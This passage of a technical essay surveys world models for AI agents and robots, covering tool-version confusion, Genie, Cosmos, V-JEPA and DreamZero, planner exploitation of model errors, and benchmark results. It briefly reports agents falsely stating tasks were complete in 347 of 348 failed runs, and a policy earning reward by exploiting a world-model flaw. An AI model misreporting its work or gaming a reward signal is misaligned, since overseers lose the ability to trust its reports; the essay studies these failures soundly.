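Most models could read the rules, matching each one to its description in words with close to 100% accuracy even when the symbols' meanings were swapped. But they made errors when they had to apply the rules to symbols that normally mean something else, despite a worked example in each prompt. Step-by-step reasoning raised Llama's score from 29% to 75% with the usual meanings but left it at 3% with swapped ones.

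Every model here except Gemini performed better with unfamiliar symbols than with familiar symbols given new meanings. If the same is true of tools as of operators, an agent is safer with a tool that has an unfamiliar name and a clear manual than with a command called "open" that closes a valve.

Gemini's results show that not every model fails, but its accuracy still fell from 69% to 26% when the meanings were swapped in computer-generated programs with a median length of about 800 lines. Notation also affected accuracy, with QwQ's dropping from 71% to 7% when Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the swapped rules in a more fine-grained form.

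These models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since appeared. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) followed up with an easier task. Open-source coding models had only to decide whether a program would run and, if not, which rule it broke. They still did especially badly with altered rules, so the length of the calculations can't be the whole explanation.

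### What the action usually does and what it does here

A model that has read about many similar tools can treat a new one as one of several possible versions. Let $d$ be the tool's description and $k$ the version. The prediction should then be

$$p(s' \mid s, a, d) = \sum_k p(k \mid a, d)\; p(s' \mid s, a, k).$$

Suppose 90% of task-list programs treat priority 1 as the most urgent and the rest treat 4 as the most urgent. If the manual describes priority only as a number from 1 to 4, 90% is a sensible estimate of the probability that 1 is the most urgent. If the manual specifies that 4 is the most urgent, that probability should fall to nearly zero. Language models typically fail by keeping it too high.

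*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studied both situations with six recent models. It used a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. One version of the calendar stored participants under "attendees" and the other under "guests". One version of the task list made 1 the highest priority and the other made 4 the highest. A request in the wrong form produced no error message. Before the final task, some agents completed a similar one on either the same version or the other. The table shows the percentage of final tasks that succeeded.

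| Documentation | No earlier task | Earlier task on the current version | Earlier task on the other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out what a number means | 63 | 100 | 23 |
| Complete | 88–100 | 100 | 26–49 |

When the documentation didn't specify how months were numbered, agents that had done no earlier task assumed the usual numbering. They always succeeded when January was month 1, but only 40% of the time when it was month 0. With complete documentation they nearly always succeeded, which is encouraging for new tools that are well documented.

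One example from the right version corrected the guess completely. An example from the wrong version was worse than no example, even when the agents could see the correct answer. For instance, they wrote "attendees" when the tool's definition listed "guests". In 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agents reported that the task was done. The experiment measured tool calls rather than stated predictions, so the agents may have copied their earlier call without predicting its effect.

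Telling agents that the service had been updated barely helped. Having them check the stored result after each change worked, but required more than twice as many calls to the model. *NovelAPIBench* (2026), which tests how models write code for programming interfaces they haven't learned, likewise finds that working examples and explicit interface details help most. The benefits of fine-tuning carried over to unseen interfaces mainly when the prompt also included their documentation, so fine-tuning seems to have taught models how to use documentation rather than removing the need for it.

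Training on real outcomes can also correct a model's mistaken predictions about familiar software. *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes an agent setting up a mail server that kept rejecting a mailing list's address. Before training as a simulator, the model predicted that changing the delivery route would fix this. After training, it correctly predicted that the server would reject the address before checking the route. Across a set of command-line tasks, the share of the model's explicit predictions that came true rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. The mail server was behaving normally, so the example shows better prediction of the software's usual behavior but doesn't test whether the model can predict exceptions.

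### Simulating a step that can't be undone

Simulation is most attractive for actions such as purchases and deletions, where checking the result afterward is too late. Li and colleagues tested it on WebShop's checkout, which ends the task. Before buying, the agent used a world model to predict whether the purchase would succeed, and it kept shopping if the prediction was no. The table gives the success rate by the maximum number of these checks allowed.

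| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |

Checking helped agents of moderate ability the most. The two strongest agents gained little, and the weakest, GPT-4o-mini, improved only from 6.0% to 7.6%. More checks weren't always better. Li and colleagues suggest this is because repeated checks changed the agent's behaviour and led it into situations where the model was less reliable.

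This world model had learned from 70,000 recorded shopping sessions, so checkout wasn't a new action for it. An agent facing an unfamiliar "confirm" button would have to rely on what such buttons usually do. If the button deletes a draft on most sites but closes the account on this one, the agent would simulate the usual effect and go ahead with the click.

Most training recordings show only one action per page, so a model learns what followed the chosen click but not what the other buttons would have done. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) instead pairs each page in its data with several possible actions and the page each one led to. This gives the model direct evidence of how the actions differ. But someone has to take each action to record its result, which is easy for a menu link and much harder to justify for a button that might close an account.

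## How reliable are today's foundation world models when actions are unusual?

At the end of 2026, the best-known foundation world models belong to three families. Google DeepMind's Genie generates worlds that people can explore, NVIDIA's Cosmos is a base model that developers adapt for robots and vehicles, and Meta's V-JEPA predicts compressed descriptions of video instead of the images themselves. Each accepts a different kind of action, so a command that is routine for one may have no equivalent in another.

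### Genie takes keys and captions

According to *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025), the model runs at 24 frames per second and stays consistent for a few minutes. It builds each frame from the earlier frames and the user's last action (TechTalks, *Why generative world models aren’t ready for real-world applications*, 2025). Google DeepMind previewed Genie 4 in October 2026. *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced on 18 November that some subscribers could use it.

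Sources differ on how long Genie 4 can run. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page gives "a few minutes" of continuous interaction. The Indian Express's *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* puts the limit for a consistent scene at two minutes. Mynavi News's *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026) cites Google's model page for about one minute of continuous control. It also reports that Genie 3 sessions can now last three minutes. These figures may measure different things, such as the session limit and the time before objects start to change. Google DeepMind acknowledges that details drift more in longer sessions and after several complex edits.

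Users control Genie 4 with a keyboard and text prompts, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026). SIMA, a Google DeepMind agent that follows instructions in virtual worlds, navigated to objects in warehouses generated by Genie 3. But The Tech Portal's *Google newly released Genie 3 can create virtual environments from text prompts* (2025) lists the narrow range of agent actions among Genie 3's limitations.

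Text prompts seem to remove this limit, since anyone can type "the robot opens the valve". In a robotics experiment, the language model Gemini 4 Argon divides a task into steps and sends them to Genie 4 as captions while the video is running. Mynavi News describes one result, a simulation of a humanoid robot playing checkers.

A caption doesn't specify the exact movement, and neither do the written instructions that Huang, Zhang and colleagues compared with recorded actions. A caption may also describe the result. If it is "the robot opens the valve and the aisle floods", Genie 4 only has to illustrate the flood. To find out whether the aisle will flood, a robot needs a model that predicts the result from the command alone.

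### Cosmos takes movements

NVIDIA launched Cosmos 3 in June 2026. NVIDIA (2026) suggests using it to interpret video, to simulate environments for training and testing, or as the basis of a world action model. According to NVIDIA's technical blog, the smaller version has 16 billion parameters and the larger has 64 billion.

*Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a shared format for actions. A robot's action consists of the change in its camera's position and angle, the change in its gripper's position and angle, and how far the gripper is open. A car's action is only the change in its own position and angle. Each type of robot or vehicle, numbered $k$, has its own layer that converts its list of action numbers $x$ into the network's internal form:

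$$z = W^{(k)} x + b^{(k)}.$$

The weights $W^{(k)}$ and $b^{(k)}$ start from scratch and learn along with the rest of the network. Suppose engineers add a valve command $u$, which is 1 for open and 0 otherwise. The layer becomes

$$z = W^{(k)} x + b^{(k)} + u\,w,$$

where $w$ is a new column of weights. If $w$ starts at zero, the model predicts the same future whether or not the robot opens the valve. If it starts at random values, the command has an arbitrary effect. Either way, the command still needs action grounding.

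Training on actions clearly helps a world model predict the movements it was built for. In a test on recordings of real robot arms, Cosmos 3 received one frame and 16 actions and predicted the next 16 frames. After the same final training on those recordings, the larger model reached a PSNR of 26.0 decibels if it had already learned from other action data and 22.7 if it had not, which means less than half the squared pixel error. The developers consider PSNR a useful stand-in over such short periods, but the test is too short to show how the model behaves over a whole task.

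A version of Cosmos 3 adapted as a robot policy succeeded at 39.7% of test tasks, compared with 28.1% for π0.5, a competing policy. This is evidence that Cosmos 3 can help control robots. Because the policy proposes its own actions, however, the result does not show that a planner can trust Cosmos 3's predictions for actions the policy would never propose.

*New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation* (Joshi, 2026) announced further models in November. *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering* (O'Shei, 2026) describes two of them. One predicts video directly from 59 joint values of a two-armed robot. With the other, an ordinary physics simulator computes movements and contacts, and the neural network only turns the result into realistic camera images.

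With this second design, an engineer who knows how the valve works can program the effects of an unprecedented action into the simulator without any footage of it, which isn't possible with a video predictor. The engineer must also program the tank, the pipes and anything else that matters, work that learned models were supposed to avoid. O'Shei considers the simulator far more reliable for testing control policies, because small errors in predicted video build up from frame to frame, though he offers no measurements.

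### V-JEPA plans one short step at a time

V-JEPA 2-AC, the version of V-JEPA 2 adapted to robot arms, provides the most direct evidence about control, because it has been used to choose actions for real arms by searching through its own predictions. An action is a change in the gripper's position, angle and opening. In tests by Assran and colleagues, the model compared 800 candidate actions in each of ten rounds, looking only one action ahead, and took about 16 seconds to choose each action. A version of the earlier Cosmos model took about four minutes with a tenth as many candidates. To pick up an object and put it down elsewhere, the arm needed pictures of intermediate goals as well as the final goal.

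*What Should a Robot Dream About?* gives a formula for the cost of such planning:

$$\text{model queries per action} = N \times H \times I \times K,$$

where $N$ is the number of candidates, $H$ the number of steps ahead, $I$ the number of rounds and $K$ the number of passes the network needs for each prediction. For V-JEPA 2-AC this is $800 \times 1 \times 10 \times 1 = 8{,}000$. A video generator such as the November Cosmos models, which O’Shei reports need four denoising steps, would take 32,000 passes for the same search, each through a much larger network.

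V-JEPA 2-AC predicts a single future, so $K$ is 1. The essay points out that a model trained this way with squared error learns the average of the possible futures, which may itself be impossible. If opening the valve bursts a hose 30% of the time, the average lies 30% of the way from an intact hose to a burst one. V-JEPA 2-AC is instead trained with absolute error, which favours the median of each number it predicts. If one of those numbers records whether the hose is burst, the best prediction is an intact hose, which leaves out the 30% risk. Generators such as Cosmos can produce several different futures for the same action, so in principle they can represent the risk.

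| System | Actions it accepts | Length of a prediction | Speed | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | Movement keys, text for events | A few minutes | 24 frames per second | People explore its worlds, and SIMA has acted in them |
| Genie 4 | Keys and text | From about one minute to a few, depending on the account | Real time | Exploration, with early robot simulations driven by captions |
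| Cosmos 3 | Changes in pose and grip | 16 frames in its test on robot arms | Four denoising steps in the November models | Simulation, and as the basis of robot policies |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Changes in the gripper's pose and opening | One action ahead | About 16 seconds per action | Planning for real robot arms |

### Good directions from a bad map

A model can perform almost perfectly on ordinary sequences of actions and fail after a small departure from them. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The next turn it produced was nearly always legal.

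They then forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's choice with a different legal turn. Replacing about 1% of turns reduced the share of valid routes from nearly 100% to about two thirds. At that rate, a route of 40 turns has only a 33% chance ($1 - 0.99^{40}$) of containing at least one detour. If a typical route were about that long, the model would have failed on nearly every route with a detour.

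Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by the model's directions and found streets that don't exist, some of them running over others. The model could still give good directions because efficient routes rarely exposed these mistakes. Models trained on random walks around the city handled detours much better, so the failure came partly from the training routes and not only from the type of network.

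A detour is a new combination of actions, so even the easiest kind of action expansion can reveal errors in a model's map. The warehouse robot could have the same problem if its recordings contain only efficient deliveries.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a model that predicts accurately has learned the rule behind the data. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' positions accurately, then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet. A model that had learned Newton's law of gravity should have adapted easily, but the formula that best described this model's force predictions did not resemble Newton's law and changed from one sample of solar systems to the next.

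This matters when an agent gains new actions. A model that had learned the law of gravity could also predict what happens when a spacecraft fires its engine, even though none of the orbits include that event. A model that has learned only the typical shapes of orbits has no basis for that prediction.

Neither result shows that sequence models can't learn maps or laws. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) revisited the orbit problem with models trained to predict positions as continuous numbers from slightly corrupted histories. These models learned coherent orbits, and those that also received only the most recent positions developed internal representations of Newtonian forces. That limit works because a planet's next position depends only on its recent motion. It would not suit a robot that has to remember whether somebody filled the tank an hour ago.

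No one has repeated these two tests on Genie 4 or Cosmos 3, which are vastly larger and were trained on far more varied data. *What Should a Robot Dream About?* questions whether size alone will help. It cites experiments in which larger video models accurately predicted physical events within the range of their training data but failed outside it, apparently because they imitated the closest training example.

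### Almost picking up the cup

For robots, many of the most important unusual actions are ordinary movements that go slightly wrong. *World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that video models often predict success when the gripper narrowly misses an object. A likely cause is that robot recordings contain few mistakes, a shortage Gao and colleagues also noted.

Liu and colleagues started from Cosmos-Predict 2, an earlier NVIDIA model, and trained it on 35,000 simulated recordings of successes and failures. For each new task they added about 50 successful attempts and 50 near-misses. They trained the model to predict both the video and whether the attempt had succeeded. They then gave it recorded actions and checked whether its video ended with the same outcome as the real attempt.

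| Training | First simulated task | Second simulated task | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92% | 90% | 90% |
| Without near-misses | 60% | 66% | 54% |
| Without predicting success | 68% | 70% | 80% |

If half the test recordings were failures, 54% would be little better than chance. Near-misses made a large difference even though every version used the same commands and started from the same video model. Across all eight tasks, the full method's video showed the right outcome 88.5% of the time. Each task had only 50 test samples, and they resembled the training data, so that figure shouldn't be taken as an estimate for unusual actions.

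For unusual actions, Liu and colleagues provide only pictures. They gave the model four kinds of case that its training for the task hadn't included. In one, the plate started directly in front of the mug. In the other three, the arm moved to the right and came back, took a detour before picking up the mug, or swung back and forth. The generated frames closely match the real ones, but four illustrated cases don't establish an error rate, and readers can't tell how many others the researchers tried. All four also use the arm's existing commands, so at most they show that the model can handle new combinations of them.

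Predictions still get worse over long sequences. The similarity between predicted and real video fell from 23.6 decibels at 200 frames to 20.2 at 300, so the pixel error more than doubled. Liu and colleagues left out a set of longer tasks for this reason. Generating 24 frames took about six seconds on a machine with several powerful graphics processors, or about 75 seconds for 300 frames. That is fast enough to train a policy overnight but too slow to compare thousands of plans while a robot waits.

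### Scoring a model by what its user achieves

The most practical way to test a world model is to let an agent use it and count how often the agent succeeds. Researchers call this a closed-loop test because each action changes the situation in which the agent chooses the next one.

*World-in-World* (2025) tests video models this way in simulated environments, with tasks such as navigation and handling objects. Following actions correctly mattered more for success than image quality did. Further training on recordings with actions also helped more than switching to a better video generator. These findings agree with the near-miss results and suggest that how good a simulated valve looks is weak evidence that the simulation is accurate.

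Other benchmarks run robot policies inside a world model and score them. *What Should a Robot Dream About?* describes WorldEval and WorldGym, which do this, and WorldArena, which includes it among its tests. Google has evaluated its Gemini Robotics policies in a simulator built on a video generator. The essay argues that evaluation is less demanding than control, since the model only has to rank the policies correctly. Developers can check the ranking by running a few of the policies on a real robot and calculating the rank correlation between the two orders, which is 1 when they match exactly and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

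A model can be seriously wrong about a new action even when its rankings correlate well with the true ones overall. Suppose a model ranks 20 old policies in exactly the right order, and then a policy that opens the valve is added. The model doesn't predict the flood and ranks the new policy first, although it is really the worst of the 21. The rank correlation is still 0.73. With only five old policies, it would be 0.14. Developers who rely on a correlation computed mostly from familiar policies could therefore install the one that floods the warehouse.

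### Why a planner finds the model's mistakes

Evers and colleagues tried to counter model exploitation, in which a planner picks actions whose value the model overestimates. This can happen even when the model's estimates are right on average, because the planner picks the action that looks best rather than an average one.

Suppose the robot has three familiar actions, whose values the model predicts exactly. Delivering a parcel earns 5 points, tidying a shelf earns 3, and waiting earns nothing. Engineers then add some new actions that each earn 2 points. For each new action, the model predicts 6 points with probability 0.25, 2 points with probability 0.5, and −2 points with probability 0.25. The average prediction is 2, so the model has no bias. But whenever the model predicts 6 points for a new action, the planner will prefer that action to delivering a parcel.

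If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ new actions looks better than the delivery is $1 - 0.75^n$:

| New actions | Chance of choosing an overestimated one | Points the model predicts for the choice | Points the robot really earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 25% | 5.25 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 44% | 5.44 | 3.69 |
| 5 | 76% | 5.76 | 2.71 |
| 10 | 94% | 5.94 | 2.17 |

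As the robot gains more actions, its plans are predicted to work better but actually work worse. If its predictions were perfect, the extra actions would do no harm because the robot would ignore them. Decision-focused and broad models are equally vulnerable to this problem, because the harm depends on how large the prediction errors for the new actions are compared with the real differences between actions.

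Long searches make the problem worse. If each prediction has a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$ and no bias, the expected size of the largest overestimate among $n$ candidates is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \ln n}.$$

This is about $2.1\sigma$ for 10 candidates and about $3.7\sigma$ for 800. It grows slowly, so reducing $\sigma$ usually helps more than examining fewer candidates.

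When a model predicts only success or failure, even a small error rate can be dangerous. Suppose it predicts success for 10% of the actions that would fail. A planner that considers 20 such actions has an 88% chance of finding at least one that seems to work.

World-VLA-Loop gives a real example of a policy exploiting an error in a world model. Liu and colleagues trained a policy inside their model to push a cube into a dustpan, but the policy learned to move the gripper in front of the cube, which doesn't push it anywhere. The first version of the model had never learned what such a movement does and rewarded it. The policy found this error through ordinary training towards higher predicted reward, without a planner searching for one.

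### Penalties, limits and trying it for real

One remedy is to distrust predictions that are uncertain. Developers can train several models and treat their disagreement as a sign of ignorance, as in the penalty that Evers and colleagues added to TD-MPC2's successor. If $\mu(a)$ is the average prediction for action $a$ and $\sigma(a)$ measures the disagreement, the planner chooses the action with the highest

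$$\mu(a) - \kappa\,\sigma(a),$$

where a larger $\kappa$ makes it more cautious.

In the example above, the standard deviation of each new prediction is about 2.8 points. If the disagreement measures this correctly and $\kappa = 0.5$, the penalty is 1.4 points, which lowers an overestimate of 6 points to 4.6. The robot then always chooses the delivery and earns 5 points, however many bad new actions it has.

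But the same penalty can make the robot reject a good action. Suppose a single new action earns 6 points, and the model predicts 10, 6 or 2 with the same probabilities as before. Without a penalty, the robot chooses the new action 75% of the time and earns 5.75 points on average. With the penalty, it chooses the new action only when the model predicts 10, and its average falls to 5.25. No value of $\kappa$ is right for both cases, because the robot doesn't know in advance whether its new action is good.

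Disagreement also misses errors that all the models share. For example, if they all learned from the careful operators' recordings, they would all predict that opening the valve is safe. Training several copies of a model with billions of parameters is also expensive, and generating several videos from one model isn't a full substitute. Differences between the videos reflect the randomness the model predicts, but every video can show the same wrong outcome.

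Limiting the search takes fewer resources. In the example with ten new actions, a planner that considers only two of them chooses an overestimated action 44% of the time instead of 94%. Planners can also look only a short way ahead and replan after each real action, as V-JEPA 2-AC does, so errors have less time to build up. Or they can stay close to actions the agent has used before, which is one effect of MuZero's policy prior. All these limits make the robot less likely to find a new action's real benefits, especially if they appear only several steps later.

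The best-supported remedy in these experiments is to test the plan in the real world and use the results to correct the model. After their policy had learned to exploit the first model, Liu and colleagues ran the policy on the real robot, added the results to the training data and retrained both the model and the policy. The table gives the success rates on the two real tasks.

| Stage | Placing a cup | Pushing a cube |
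|---|---|---|
| Before training in the world model | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| After the first round | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| After the second round | 50.0% | 53.3% |

The first two rows come from 30 attempts per task, so a difference of 13 points is only four attempts. Still, both tasks improved in both rounds. The new data were also well chosen, because the policy had led the researchers to the movements where the model was most wrong.

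*What Should a Robot Dream About?* recommends a similar division of work, with the model eliminating weak policies and the real robot testing the best ones. It also suggests distrusting a high score if the policy leads the model into unfamiliar situations. By that rule, any policy that uses the new valve is suspect until someone has tested it. Researchers can put the cube back in a few seconds after a failed push, but a failed valve test may flood an aisle, so engineers would want to test the policy first on a nearly empty tank or with the supply pipe closed.

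## Can one model be both broad and focused on the decision?

Many systems combine broad and decision-focused training. How they combine the two affects how much of the broad training is still usable when a robot gains a new command, such as opening a valve.

### Adding, freezing and fine-tuning

One option is to add a predictive loss to a value-focused model, as Anand and colleagues did with MuZero. Training then reduces

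$$L = L_{\text{decision}} + \lambda L_{\text{prediction}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much prediction matters. In the earlier camera example, a blurred gauge added 2.25 to the prediction error. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it adds only 0.225 to the total loss. If tracking the gauge takes up capacity that could otherwise cut the reward error by 0.3, training favours dropping the gauge. With $\lambda = 1$, training favours keeping it. So adding a predictive loss doesn't guarantee that the model will track the water level.

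A predictive loss can also help a robot policy that does no planning. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) compares a policy trained only to output actions with four versions that also learn to predict the future. All four did better on the standard LIBERO tasks and on LIBERO-Plus, which varies conditions such as lighting, camera position and layout. Learning to predict helped more than the extra network capacity alone. None of the tests gave the robot new commands.

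Another option is to freeze a broad model and train small networks, called heads, to turn its internal representation into rewards, values or actions. Training a head doesn't erase the frozen model's information about the gauge, but if the model had already blurred the gauge, the head can't restore it. *LeanWAM* (2026) builds a robot policy on frozen video models. *One from Infinity* (2026) attaches a small action network to a pretrained video model, and attributes its good results with 50 demonstrations per task partly to the action network's small size.

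A reward head would predict how many points the robot earns for opening the valve. To plan further ahead, the robot also needs to predict the state that follows, so the engineers would have to train a predictor that takes the new command as input, as Assran and colleagues did for a robot arm's movements.

The third option is to fine-tune the whole model on the task. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that this worked better than training only a small set of added parameters. But if engineers fine-tune the whole model only on delivery rewards, training can repurpose the capacity that represented the gauge.

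Keeping the predictive loss during fine-tuning reduces this risk. According to NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, two robot policies built on video models, DreamZero and Fast-WAM, worked best when they continued learning to predict video while they learned actions. But this protects only the model's knowledge of what the fine-tuning video shows. If the robot's recordings contain no water tanks, a model can predict the recordings perfectly and still lose what it had learned about tanks. To prevent that, engineers could mix some of the pretraining video into the fine-tuning data.

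The design of the part that produces actions also matters. Fast-WAM and Faster-WAM start from the same video model and do about equally well on standard LIBERO tasks, but on LIBERO-Plus, Faster-WAM succeeded in 78.3% of attempts and Fast-WAM in 51.5%. *Faster-WAM* (2026) attributes the difference to concentrating the network's capacity in the video model rather than a separate action module. A good score on familiar tasks may therefore not show how much of its broad training a system has lost.

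### How DreamZero turns video prediction into actions

A world action model is a robot policy that is built on a pretrained video model and predicts future observations and actions together. According to NVIDIA, some generate a video first and then infer the actions that would produce it, while others generate both at once. Fast-WAM learns from video prediction during training but skips it when controlling the robot.

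DreamZero, which Ye and colleagues at NVIDIA presented in February 2026, generates both at once. It starts from Wan 2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters. Let $o$ be the future video, $a$ the future actions, $h$ the camera images so far, $c$ the written instruction and $q$ the positions of the robot's joints. DreamZero learns the joint probability

$$p(o, a \mid h, c, q) = p(o \mid h, c, q)\; p(a \mid h, o, q).$$

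The first factor predicts the video a robot would record while following the instruction. The second predicts the commands that match that video. Ye and colleagues train one network to learn both because they expect this to keep the video and commands better matched.

During training, the network receives recorded video and actions mixed with random noise, and learns which direction leads from the noise back to the recording. To control a robot, DreamZero works as follows:

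1. It receives recent camera images, the joint positions and an instruction such as "fold the shirt".
2. It starts from random noise in place of the next 1.6 seconds of video and the 48 commands for that period.
3. It removes the noise from both in one or more steps.
4. The robot carries out the commands while the network computes the next set.
5. Real camera images replace the predicted ones in the network's memory, so errors in the generated video don't build up.

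On one graphics processor, the unoptimized system took about 5.7 seconds to produce each set of commands. Ye and colleagues reduced this to 0.15 seconds on two high-end GB200 processors, which allows about seven updates per second. To reach that speed, they cut denoising steps from four to one. In ten attempts at each setting, average progress on a table-clearing task was 74% with one step and 83% with four, a difference within the margin of error.

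### How well does it work?

Ye and colleagues compared DreamZero with vision-language-action models, robot policies built on models pretrained on images and text. They trained DreamZero and the competing models on the same data, about 500 hours of a two-armed robot doing varied tasks. The best competitors had also been trained on thousands of hours of data from other robots. They tested every model in new places with new objects and gave partial credit for unfinished tasks.

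| Test | DreamZero | Best vision-language-action model |
|---|---|---|
| Two-armed robot, tasks in the training data | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| Two-armed robot, tasks absent from the training data | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Single arm, tasks absent from the training data | 49% | 33% |

The reported gain of more than twofold comes from the first two rows. In the third, DreamZero fully completed 9 of 40 attempts (22.5%), while the two competitors completed 5 (12.5%) and 3 (7.5%). *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) warns that it is hard to distinguish similar policies with 25 or fewer attempts per condition, and 40 isn't many more.

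The training data may also have favoured DreamZero. Ye and colleagues collected varied recordings with little repetition because they expected a model that predicts video to learn well from them. When they trained the models further on many recordings of a single task, DreamZero clearly did best on one of three tasks and roughly matched the best competitor on the other two.

Broad pretraining still seems to matter. A version of DreamZero built on a 5-billion-parameter video model averaged 21% on simple tasks, while the 14-billion version averaged 50%. Ye and colleagues found that the smaller model more often generated impossible events and then acted on them.

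They also adapted DreamZero to another two-armed robot using 55 recordings of 11 tasks, about 30 minutes of what they call play data. The adapted robot followed instructions to pick up and place objects that weren't in those recordings, such as pumpkins and teddy bears. This is action grounding for a new body with very little data. But the two robots have similar two-fingered grippers, and the paper's main text gives no success rate for the adapted robot.

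Another experiment added video of people or of the other robot doing the tasks missing from the training data, without recorded actions. With 12 minutes of human video, the original robot's average progress on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%, and with 20 minutes of robot video it rose to 55.4%. Both gains are less than one and a half times their standard error, so they are encouraging but not conclusive. The robot already had every command it needed, so it learned new combinations of those commands from the videos.

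### A policy can't judge every new action

DreamZero is a policy because it receives an instruction and produces its own actions. Its success on a new robot doesn't show that it can predict the result of an arbitrary command. The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training* reports that DreamDojo instead takes motor commands and generates the outcome, so a planner can use it to compare commands.

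In principle, the joint probability that a world action model learns also contains the effect of each action:

$$p(o \mid a, h, c, q) = \frac{p(o, a \mid h, c, q)}{p(a \mid h, c, q)}.$$

If nobody in the recordings gave command $a$ in that situation, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the data don't determine the answer.

Suppose 100 recordings with the instruction "air the tank" all show an operator opening the valve on an empty tank. If a robot beside a full tank gets the same instruction, its world action model might generate a video of a dry aisle and the command to open the valve, because the two always occurred together in the recordings. Ye and colleagues found that most of DreamZero's failures began with a mistake in the generated video, which the robot then carried out. In this example, the video would show a success, but the robot would flood the aisle.

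Some related designs are more flexible. According to NVIDIA, UWM adds separate amounts of noise to video and actions, which should let a user fix the action and generate only the video. *OpenWAM* uses a shared video model and separately trained models of how video and actions are related, so engineers might be able to teach such a system a new command without retraining its video model. Either design would still need data on what the valve does to a full tank.

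### Praxis-1 and the public rankings

Runway, which develops video generators, introduced a world action model called Praxis-1 on 30 September 2026. Runway's *Praxis-1 is now available* describes a model that receives camera images, the robot's state and a task, and outputs actions, so it too is a policy. Runway has released the weights for commercial use and says developers can adapt the model to new robots by fine-tuning it.

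RoboLab-120 tests robot policies on 120 simulated tasks. NVIDIA staff run the experiments, according to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, so the benchmark is independent of Runway but not of DreamZero's developers. The table shows some of the results NVIDIA had listed by 13 November 2026, each from 1,200 attempts.

| Policy | Type | Success rate | Parameters | Graphics memory |
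|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiMind v0.5 | Vision-language-action | 49.2% | 8 billion | 30 GiB |
| Praxis-1 | World action | 46.2% | 27.3 billion | About 70 GB |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | World action | 36.8% | 16 billion | 40 GB |
| π0.5 | Vision-language-action | 28.0% | 3.3 billion | Over 8 GB |
| DreamZero | World action | 25.7% | 14 billion | Two processors with 80 GB each |

Praxis-1 did much better than DreamZero but slightly worse than a smaller vision-language-action model. The top entry, an agent built around a language model, scored 86.0%. These results don't suggest that either type of pretraining is always better.

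DreamZero ranks below π0.5 in RoboLab-120 but above it in RoboArena, where several groups run tests on real robots. In April 2026, DreamZero scored 1750 in RoboArena and π0.5 scored 1622. If the scores follow the usual Elo scale, DreamZero would win about two thirds of direct comparisons. Its deficit in RoboLab-120 is 28 attempts out of 1,200, which could easily be chance.

The choice of tasks can also decide a ranking. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, briefly led the RoboDojo benchmark. Astra did very well on tasks that required general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, but struggled with precise movements. A benchmark with a few more precision tasks might have had a different leader. None of these rankings measures how well a policy works with a newly added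 command.

### When does a broad model pay for itself?

A simple calculation can help engineers decide whether a broad model is worth its cost. Let $B$ and $F$ be the initial costs of a broad and a focused model, and let $b$ and $f$ be the costs of updating each one after an action expansion. After $n$ expansions the totals are $B + bn$ and $F + fn$. They are equal when

$$n = \frac{B - F}{f - b}.$$

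With the illustrative values $B = 100$, $F = 10$, $b = 1$ and $f = 10$, the two models' totals are equal at 10 expansions. The focused model therefore has the lower total for three expected upgrades during the warehouse robot's life, and the broad model has the lower total for 20.

Starting from a model someone else has already trained lowers $B$. NVIDIA roughly estimates that training a 14-billion-parameter video model and turning it into a robot policy takes 51 zettaFLOPs (one zettaFLOP is $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations). A developer who starts from an existing video model needs only about 9. If $B$ fell in the same proportion, it would drop from 100 to about 18, and the broad model would break even at the first expansion. The estimate leaves out the work of collecting robot data.

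A broad model is less attractive if it runs more slowly. World action models that generate video while controlling a robot commonly take 590 to 800 milliseconds for each set of actions, compared with about 190 for π0.5, according to the same NVIDIA article. They can be faster, though, and *ResWAM* (2026) reports 92 milliseconds for its own world action model. A smaller model can also be fast. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs How World Action Models Reshape Robot Manipulation* gives a control rate of 15 Hz for a 4-billion-parameter version of Cosmos 3 running on the robot's own computer. But that version succeeded in only 22.9% of attempts on RoboLab-120, compared with 36.8% for the 16-billion-parameter version.

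Generating actions without video saves time. *Flex-π* (2026) found that it also worked better than generating both when the camera, lighting or background changed, but worse when the robot, instructions or layout changed.

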